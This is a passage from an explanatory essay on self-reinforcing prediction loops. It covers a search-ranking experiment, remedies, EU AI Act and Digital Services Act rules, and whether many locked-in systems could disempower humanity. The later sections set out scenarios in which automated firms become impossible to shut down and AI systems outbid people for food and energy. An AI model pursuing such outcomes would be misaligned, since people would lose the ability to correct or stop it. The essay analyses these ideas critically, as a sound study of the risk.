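Here z(u) is what person u does now, z_f(u) is what they would do after the change, and dist is the difference between the two. Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022) give the example of a navigation app and ask whether a city's traffic would change if the app altered its recommendations. If one possible alteration would make 300 of 1,000 drivers switch roads, and dist counts each switch as 1, the app's performative power is at least 0.3. Testing any single change gives a minimum for performative power, as Google's rerouting experiment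 did for its own app.

A firm with little performative power can do no better than fit its model to existing behaviour, while a firm with a lot can also profit by steering people. A video platform, for instance, might reward creators for making very similar videos because their audiences would then be easier to predict. Hardt and colleagues analysed a theoretical market in which a monopoly had the most power when it could tailor its decisions to each user, while two firms with interchangeable services could have none. Performative power does not measure whether a firm uses its influence well or how long the effects would last.

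Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) measured performative power in online search in *An Engine Not a Camera*, a paper named after MacKenzie's book. They recruited 85 people to install a browser extension that altered pages of search results before they appeared. For each search, the extension randomly showed either the normal page or one of six altered versions, which included swapping two results or hiding advertisements. The change took about 40 milliseconds, and participants in a trial run gave no sign of noticing. Between September 2023 and January 2024 the extension recorded 56,971 clicks, of which 45,625 remained after cleaning. Almost 99 per cent of the clicks were on Google.

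| Change to the page | Effect on clicks for Google's original first result |
|---|---|
| Swapped with the second result | Fell from 43% to 24% of clicks |
| Swapped with the third result | Fell by 27 percentage points, more than half |
| Moved down one place, with advertisements and shopping boxes above it | Lost 66% of its clicks |

The last figure comes from searches where Google normally displays a shopping box. These searches accounted for only 3.2 per cent of clicks, but they matter because of the Google Shopping case. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for moving rival price-comparison sites down its results while giving its own service a prominent box, and the EU's highest court upheld the decision in 2024. Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt give the example of a rival that gets 80 per cent of its visitors from Google, 70 per cent of them while it is among the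 top two results. Changes like those in the Shopping case could redirect about 30 per cent of its traffic.

The experiment also found that the first result received the most clicks in every order tested. If a search engine ranked results only by total clicks, its click data would therefore support almost any order it started with, so each order was close to performatively stable. Quality still had some effect, because Google's original first result received more clicks in first place than other results did there.

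This is unusually direct evidence of how a ranking can confirm itself, but the ranking was not locked in. The search engine's operator could shuffle the results on a small share of pages at any time to find out which results people prefer. The participants were acquaintances and contacts of the researchers, not a representative sample. The experiment measured immediate clicks, so it could not show whether people would change search engines after months of worse results. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner add that such a measurement gives a minimum estimate of a platform's power only if one person's results do not affect another's behaviour.

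### Remedies and their costs

An operator that finds a harmful loop can do several things about it alone. Other remedies need cooperation or a public authority.

| Remedy | Main cost | Who can apply it |
|---|---|---|
| Use a mixture of models | Similar people receive different predictions | One operator |
| Choose models by their outcomes | Trials, and agreement on which outcomes are good | One operator |
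| Explore deliberately | Some worse decisions at first | One operator, where the law allows |
| Slow or loosen the coupling | Slower or less precise decisions | One operator for its own loop, several for a shared one |
| Diversify operators | Duplicated work, and possibly less stability | Usually a competition authority or public buyer |
| Price the harm to others | Measuring the harm, and charging people with no alternative | A public authority |
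| Set the goal before forecasting | Checking the result and paying for corrections | A public authority, for shared systems |

**Mixtures of models.** Farina and Perdomo's method of September 2026 stabilises a loop with few releases. The operator releases a model, collects the data it produces, and calculates the direction of a better fit. This rules out some of the possible models, and the next release comes from near the middle of those that remain. At the end, the operator calculates how often to use each model, without further releases.

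In the flood example, the forecaster starts at 0.5. The flood team acts, no flood follows, and the forecast looks too high. The forecaster then tries 0.25, but this leads to a flood, so the forecast looks too low. By halving the range each time, the forecaster reaches 0.499 on the tenth release and so arrives at the earlier mixture of 0.499 and 0.5.

Ignoring constant factors, the new method needs about 70 releases for a model with ten parameters and a tolerance of 0.001. A no-regret algorithm whose average regret shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of rounds would need about a million. But for a model with a million parameters, the new method would need about seven million releases at the same tolerance. Farina and Perdomo proved that when the tolerance is very small, no method can do much better in the worst case.

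**Choosing by outcomes.** Under the stable mixture, the town still floods in half of all weeks. A constant forecast of 0.5 would have practically the same average squared error and would prevent every flood, but a forecaster who retrained on the results would abandon it because they would see no floods. An operator who cares about floods therefore has to judge forecasts by how many floods follow. Van Amsterdam and colleagues similarly want hospitals to judge models by whether patients do better.

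Fybish and Susnjak describe the philosopher Khosrowi's warning that letting values shape a model can undermine its credibility. If a forecaster publishes a forecast for its effect, residents who hear every week that a flood is as likely as not, and never see one, may stop listening. The forecaster could avoid this by publishing a true forecast for each course of action, saying that the river will flood if the team stays at home and will not flood if it goes out. The team could then choose what to do.

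**Exploration.** The navigation app that overestimated the time on a back road could correct its error by sending ten drivers down that road. If the estimate had been right, each driver would have lost five minutes, a small loss for a city. But the drivers would not have agreed to it, and the same reasoning is much harder to accept when the test is a loan or a medical treatment.

**Slower or looser coupling.** An operator can retrain less often, or move only part of the way towards each new model. Mahrous and Di Pietro call damped retraining a natural way to stabilise several predictors at once, but leave the details to future work. Damping calms oscillations, but as the two banks showed, it only slows errors that keep growing in the same direction. It also means that mistakes take longer to correct.

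Loosening the coupling means making actions depend less on predictions. Suppose one of those two banks made its interest rates half as sensitive to its scores, and this halved its model's effect on both banks' data. The spectral radius would fall from 1.1 to about 0.82, so the pair would be certain to settle. Among the twelve lenders, whose spectral radius was 1.05, one lender making the same change would lower it only to 1.02, but two would lower it to 0.99, so a minority could stabilise the whole market. However, those two would bear the cost of pricing risk less precisely while all twelve would benefit, so each lender has a reason to wait for others to change.

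**Adding more operators** helps when the problem is that everyone relies on one model, as may have happened in the rent case. It can also make things worse, since the arrival of more lenders removed the guarantee of stability. A regulator would need to know which problem it faces, and whether the supposed rivals buy their predictions from the same supplier.

A toll on the narrow roads of the Braess town would make each driver take account of the delay they cause others. But only a body with authority over the roads can charge it, and it falls hardest on people who cannot travel another way. Prices are also hard to set when the harm one operator causes depends on what the others do, as with the lenders. Setting the goal first, as in vision-led planning, instead addresses measures that leave out what matters. A planner can propose a new goal, but replacing a measure written into law can require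 new legislation, such as California's Senate Bill 743.

### What European law requires

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act covers feedback loops in high-risk AI systems that continue to learn after they go on the market or into use. Providers must develop these systems to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence the input for future operations, and must address any such loops with appropriate mitigation measures. High-risk uses, listed in Annex III, include credit scoring and recruitment. AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products is also high-risk.

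No provider has to obey this rule yet. The requirements for the listed uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation of that year, postponed them, partly because the technical standards were not ready. By October 2026 only one standard had appeared, on quality management. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the requirements will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and says they merely bought time.

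Even once it applies, Article 15 may miss many of the loops that matter. A bank could freeze its model and replace it each year with one trained on the previous year's loans. The loop would be the same, but the bank's lawyers could argue that neither model continues to learn. The word "biased" is also open to dispute, because the cancer centre's predictions were correct after retraining. Under the Act's 2024 text, most systems already in use when the rules begin are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The longest-established systems, where lock-in is most likely, would therefore have the most time to comply.

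The Digital Services Act is already in force. It places extra duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 34 they must assess the systemic risks that come from the design, functioning or use of their services, including their algorithms, at least once a year and before launching features likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The law names four groups of risks:

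- the spread of illegal content
- harm to fundamental rights
- harm to civic debate, elections or public security
- harm connected with gender-based violence, public health, children, or people's physical and mental well-being

Article 35 requires platforms to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against these risks, such as testing and adapting their recommender systems. Platforms must also pay for an independent audit every year. Article 40 lets approved researchers request data to study the risks, which could give outsiders some of the records they need to detect a loop.

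### Harm that arises between providers

Both laws mainly require each provider to examine its own system. A platform could use a held-out group to detect that its recommendations narrow people's tastes, and a lender could discover that its own interest rates cause defaults. This approach works less well when the harm depends on a combination of systems. For example, each of the twelve lenders could pass an honest assessment while the market remained unstable, which is another case of the problem of many hands.

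The Digital Services Act goes a little further than the AI Act here. When a significant systemic risk concerns several very large platforms, Article 45 allows the Commission to invite them to draw up a joint code of conduct, but only to invite them. The risk must also still belong to one of the four groups. Google Maps is one of the platforms with these duties, but adding two and a half minutes to the average journey would not obviously count as a systemic risk. Smaller navigation services fall below the user threshold, even though their drivers use the same roads.

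A body with authority over the shared environment can do more. In the flash crash, the exchange paused trading in the futures contract for everyone at once, without needing to know whose program was at fault. To detect lock-in, a city could similarly have every navigation app change its routes on the same randomly chosen days, then measure traffic with city sensors. Neither European law expressly provides for such a joint test, so for now the companies would have to agree to take part.

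## Whether many locked-in systems could add up to a catastrophe

Too many car parks make a city worse to live in, but they don't threaten anyone's survival. Some researchers argue that AI could produce similar harms, which nobody chose and nobody can easily end, in so many parts of society that people permanently lose control of their future. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, call a risk catastrophic when it affects about a tenth of the world's population but people can eventually recover, and existential when humanity could never recover its full potential. Anyone arguing that the risk is existential therefore has to show that the harm would be permanent as well as enormous.

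Pieced together from the main writings on the subject, the argument has five steps:

1. A harmful state can last even though nobody chose it and every part works as designed.
2. Competition leads companies and governments to rely less and less on people.
3. When people lose influence in one area of life, they lose it faster in others.
4. These losses continue until people cannot secure even their basic needs.
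5. By then, nobody can reverse them.

### The production web

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) tells a story in which technology companies sell software that can do most of a manager's job. Companies that use it make decisions faster and the others fall behind, so nearly every industry adopts it. Highly automated companies in construction, materials, utilities and manufacturing start to trade mainly with one another, until they form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside. They replace their workers, who receive generous retirement packages, and sell people plenty of cheap goods. They also stop using human-run banks, which are too slow for them, and this leaves regulators without a paper trail. By the time people are certain that the companies are working against humanity's long-term survival, they are too dependent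 on the companies to shut them down. The companies gradually use up or destroy things that people need and machines do not, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

In Critch's story, courts judge companies by whether consumers benefit, much as the city graded the junction only by delay to vehicles. Consumers are getting cheap goods, so critics cannot show a harm that the law recognises.

Critch then retells the story with different details but the same ending. In one version, companies automate engineering before management. In another, the banks automate too, and countries with strict regulators relax their rules after seeing laxer countries boom. Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process because it continues when somebody disrupts part of it and does not depend on who carries out each step. A group walking to a restaurant is a harmless example. Anyone who wanders off soon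 rejoins the group, and it doesn't matter who walks in front. Thomas Krendl Gilbert (tkgilbert online), who contributed to the idea, explains that roles such as producer and consumer account for such a process better than the choices of particular firms do.

In the production web, competition keeps the process going, because a company that refuses to automate loses its customers to one that does. Making a single company's AI safer would therefore not be enough. Critch also wants to reduce competitive pressure to a tolerable level and find ways for companies to cooperate more.

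Critch's retellings change who automates first, but in every version automation beats human control in the market and regulators fail to keep up. They show that the other details hardly matter if those two assumptions are true, but they give no reason to believe the assumptions. In a later post, Critch estimated a 50 per cent chance that humanity will gradually hand over control to AI and die out as a result, a personal judgment rather than a calculation from data.

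### When institutions stop needing people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give a reason to expect automation to weaken human control. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people reasonably well partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because these institutions need people in order to function. In the United States, wages and other payments for labour make up about 60 per cent of national income, and consumer spending about 70 per cent. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and soldiers might refuse an order. Even a harmful ideology needs living followers, which limits how much it can harm them.

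If AI systems did this work instead, institutions would have less reason to look after people. This could happen without any AI seeking power or disobeying anyone. Companies would choose the cheaper or faster option, and governments would do the same to keep up with other countries.

Kulveit and colleagues expect losses in one area to spread to others. Companies that profit from AI can spend the money on lobbying and advertising, win friendlier laws and public attitudes, and so make larger profits. Attempts to repair one area can also weaken another. If a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income to replace lost wages, people can still buy food, but they depend on a government that no longer depends on taxes from their work. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states that rely on oil revenue, which tend to be less accountable to their citizens.

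Kulveit and colleagues come closest to performative prediction when they discuss worker training. If employers and students expect AI to take over a skill, they invest less in teaching or learning it. Suppose hospitals expect software to read all their scans within ten years, so they train half as many radiologists. Ten years later the software still makes mistakes that a radiologist would catch, but the hospitals use it for every scan because they have too few radiologists. The forecast has come true partly because the hospitals acted on it. This could happen in many professions at once, but they do not measure whether it is happening in any.

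Kulveit and colleagues also distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today but have little say in what the economy produces or what the state does. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to get food, land or energy because AI systems outbid them. Only the second threatens survival directly, although Kulveit and colleagues would count a permanent loss of control as an existential catastrophe even if people lived comfortably.

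Automation alone would not lead from the first outcome to the second. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) includes a flowchart of a similar path, from widespread use of AI to lost jobs and then to people who cannot afford to live. A government could interrupt this path by giving people an income, as long as it still had a reason to.

### Slow decline and sudden collapse

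Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes an accumulative hypothesis in which many smaller disruptions weaken society until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. Greenhouse gases are similar, since each emission does little harm but the total can change the climate irreversibly. Kasirzadeh contrasts this with the decisive hypothesis, in which the catastrophe is a single event, such as a superintelligent machine seizing control, as philosophers often picture it.

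Kasirzadeh illustrates this by imagining the world in 2040. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made public debate nearly impossible. Criminals break into household devices and use them to attack power grids, governments watch their citizens constantly, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Society might survive any one of these problems, but each makes the others harder to deal with. A country whose citizens trust no source of news, for instance, would find it harder to organise a response to a blackout.

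In Kasirzadeh's scenario, society becomes fragile and breaks, whereas in the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe, the economy and the state may run very smoothly without serving people. Lock-in is more like gradual disempowerment, because a locked-in system returns to its old state after a disturbance. Many such systems would not by themselves make society fragile unless they also depended on one another.

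That dependence may be increasing. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) warns that AI is becoming integral to American critical infrastructure faster than operators can safeguard against the risks. Darius and colleagues suggest that a mistake in a decentralised, AI-driven electricity grid could cause a widespread blackout, but they say research on such interactions is only beginning.

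### What the documented cases support

The cases of traffic, parking, prices and policing bear on some of the five steps much more than others.

| Step | Evidence from the documented cases |
|---|---|
| A harmful state can last without a culprit | Supported. Parking minimums lasted for decades while surveyors and cities followed normal practice |
| Competition makes institutions rely less on people | Not tested |
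| Losses spread from one area to others | Plausible within transport, where roads, parking and weak bus services can reinforce one another, but not shown across society |
| Losses continue without limit | Not supported. Congestion limits traffic, and share prices recovered soon after the flash crash |
| Nobody can reverse the losses | Mostly contradicted. Cities repealed parking minimums, and California replaced vehicle delay in environmental review |

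Even if losses spread, they might not grow without limit. Suppose people lose one point of influence over the economy, and every point lost in the economy, culture or the state leads to a further loss of 0.2 points in each of the other two. The next round of losses adds 0.4 points, the one after that 0.16, and the total never exceeds 1.67. If the figure is 0.6 instead of 0.2, each round is 1.2 times as large as the last and the losses keep growing. But if the figure is 0.6 and people also resist, winning back 0.3 points in the same area for every point they have just lost, each round is 0.9 times as large as the last and the total never exceeds ten points. So areas can reinforce one another without causing runaway losses. Nobody has estimated these numbers for a real society.

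The documented cases are also a biased sample, because researchers can study only the loops that somebody noticed, and the table would omit any loop that completely hid its own harm. People also corrected the known cases through institutions that still depended on people. California's legislators needed voters, and the exchange that halted the flash crash needed human customers. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could weaken this kind of correction. If they are right, past corrections are a poor guide to future ones. But the evidence on road building or parking cannot establish their claim, because it concerns what AI will do to institutions.

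### Owners, voters and AI advisers

People would still own the automated companies, at least at first. If each company's software did what its shareholders wanted, it is hard to see why the companies would destroy the air and water that the shareholders need.

Software that serves its owner faithfully could still lead to a bad result for everyone. Suppose 100 people each own a company, and each company can build a factory that earns its owner £1 million but does £2 million of damage to a water supply that all 100 share. Each owner bears only £20,000 of the damage from their own factory, so software that served them well would build it. If all 100 companies build, each owner gains £1 million but suffers £2 million of damage. This is ordinary pollution, which governments already know how to tax or forbid, so the danger to the owners depends on whether they still have a government that will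 act.

Kulveit and colleagues cite another reply, from Millidge, who points out that England's landed aristocracy lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution despite starting from a strong position. So owning most of a country's wealth does not guarantee lasting influence when new wealth grows quickly. But the aristocrats lost power to other people and did not starve, so the example supports relative disempowerment much better than extinction.

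Voters can also elect governments that tax AI revenue, require human oversight of critical decisions or restrict what AI systems may own. Kulveit and colleagues recommend all of these but expect them to serve mostly as stopgaps. Companies have more reason to evade a rule the more profit it costs them, and a country that adopts strict rules alone may fall behind its rivals. Paz (2025) similarly argues in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* that companies adapt to regulation, so harm often moves elsewhere instead of disappearing. Paz bases this argument on the general behaviour of complex systems. California's experience is more encouraging, since the new measure changed which projects faced environmental requirements, although cities kept the old one for other purposes.

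How far governments could do without people is also uncertain. Farrell and Shalizi say in *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) that even artificial general intelligence would not make a "truly post-human bureaucracy" possible.

AI might help people keep control as well as take it from them. Kulveit and colleagues themselves propose AI delegates that would represent a person's interests faithfully and keep up with automated negotiations. When a reform would have helped a million residents but hurt a single supplier, few residents would have bothered to organise the £4 payments needed to compensate the supplier. Delegates could agree the terms and collect the money at almost no cost.

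The supplier would have AI too, and could use it to lobby more effectively. Delegates built on the same few models might share the same mistakes, or draw their users towards the same false beliefs. Good advice also helps little when people have nothing left to bargain with. Delegates would therefore do the most good if adopted early, while companies and governments still needed people's work, taxes and votes.

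### Resistance and slow institutions

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. include feedback that makes matters worse but leave out feedback that would slow the process. People who lose their jobs or their freedom tend to fight back. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811–12, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023, partly for rules on AI. Jedlička expects further resistance from skilled professionals, who may find it easier to organise than earlier workers did. AI is also unlikely to spread in the same way through Europe, China and the United States, because their institutions are so different.

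This is a strong objection to any forecast of a smooth, worldwide slide, and the arithmetic above shows why even moderate resistance could matter. Kulveit and colleagues do consider revolt, but they worry that a government with automated surveillance and weapons could prevent one. Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers' direct effect was often short-lived, that a suppressed revolt can strengthen those in power, and that past escapes do not guarantee future ones. Resistance makes the outcome harder to predict but does not ensure a good one.

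Other critics doubt that the process will be fast. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) accept that AI will transform society, but expect the pace to depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on how fast AI improves. They build on the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), in which Narayanan and Kapoor compared AI to electricity and the internet. They see existing institutions as a source of stability, but one that needs serious reform. They also call resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected defence against AI risks.

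If they are right about the pace, people will have more time to notice problems. But slow institutions also correct mistakes slowly, as California did with vehicle delay. The extra time helps only if somebody uses it to measure what is happening. Kulveit and colleagues suggest some measures, such as the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make.

Resilience would help most against the collapse that Kasirzadeh describes. A hospital that can work on paper when its software fails, or a grid that can isolate a faulty region, prevents one failure from causing the next. This kind of resilience would help less against gradual disempowerment, where nothing breaks down. Resilience to that would mean keeping enough trained people and working alternatives to be able to stop using an AI system. A hospital that continued to train radiologists could keep working if its AI system failed and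 could also choose to stop using it.

### The AI race as a forecast

AI developers often say they move fast because their rivals do. Each expects the others to move fast, so it does too, and the new models it releases confirm the others' expectations. Critch lists this kind of race, in which companies with high safety standards fall behind, as an example of a robust agent-agnostic process, but notes that industries have also raced towards higher standards.

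Whether the race is a self-fulfilling forecast depends on what a developer would do if it expected its rivals to slow down. Suppose two developers each choose between going slowly and racing. These invented numbers show how good each result is for the developer making the choice.

| | The other goes slowly | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| Go slowly | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

A developer that is sure what the other will do does best by doing the same, whether that is going slowly or racing. With these numbers, racing is the better choice whenever the chance that the other will race is above one in three. The forecast therefore determines the outcome, and both developers could end up racing even though both would prefer not to.

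Suppose that racing alone is worth 5 instead of 3, perhaps because the winner would dominate the market. Each developer then does better by racing, whatever it expects the other to do. The race looks the same from outside, but forecasts no longer cause it, and reassurance would not end it. To end it, developers would need a rule with penalties that made racing less attractive.

Developers also find it harder to reassure one another when there are many of them. If each of ten rivals has an independent 5 per cent chance of racing, there is about a 40 per cent chance that at least one will race. If one racer is enough to ruin the result for those who go slowly, a developer that trusts each rival almost completely may still decide to race.

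In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies wrote in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement with 1,171 signatures, that their companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and that competition strongly discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing automated AI development. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, described this as a request for tools to slow AI if needed. That is more accurate than ABC7's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), which presented it as a call to slow down.

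The statement is good evidence that no single company controls the pace. The signatories include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, who are in a better position than most to know what their companies could do alone. The statement also shows that they know the pressure comes partly from what companies expect of one another, whereas Biggs's definition of a self-fulfilling prophecy requires some people to misunderstand the loop. The race may therefore be more like the convention of driving on the left, which people knowingly follow because they expect others to.

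But the statement also counts against the idea that nobody could control the race. Millions of drivers cannot meet to agree on their routes, but only a few companies train the most advanced models, and senior people at several of them signed the statement. One signatory, John Schulman of Thinking Machines, wrote that the statement helps establish common knowledge that developers may need to coordinate, and he wanted them to start designing ways to do so before the government gets involved. The developers in the table lack that common knowledge. If the real payoffs resemble those in the table, such statements could help make the forecast of a race self-defeating. Jedlička describes a similar possibility on a larger scale, in which fear of advanced AI leads people to hold it back, and another in which they ignore the warnings and it arrives anyway.

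Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, also called for a slowdown in September 2026, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported it. In November Amodei proposed legislation that could make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies would shape the rules for their own benefit.

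A leader may support a joint slowdown sincerely, or because supporting one that may never happen requires no sacrifice. Leaders who say that no company can slow down alone may even speed up the race by signaling to rivals that their own companies won't. "Nobody controls it" is also a convenient excuse for companies that profit from moving fast, much as the problem of many hands can be for officials. Developers could show that they are sincere by publicly promising to slow down if their rivals did and inspectors could check. A company that refused to promise even that would be racing for advantage, and could no longer blame what it expects rivals to do.
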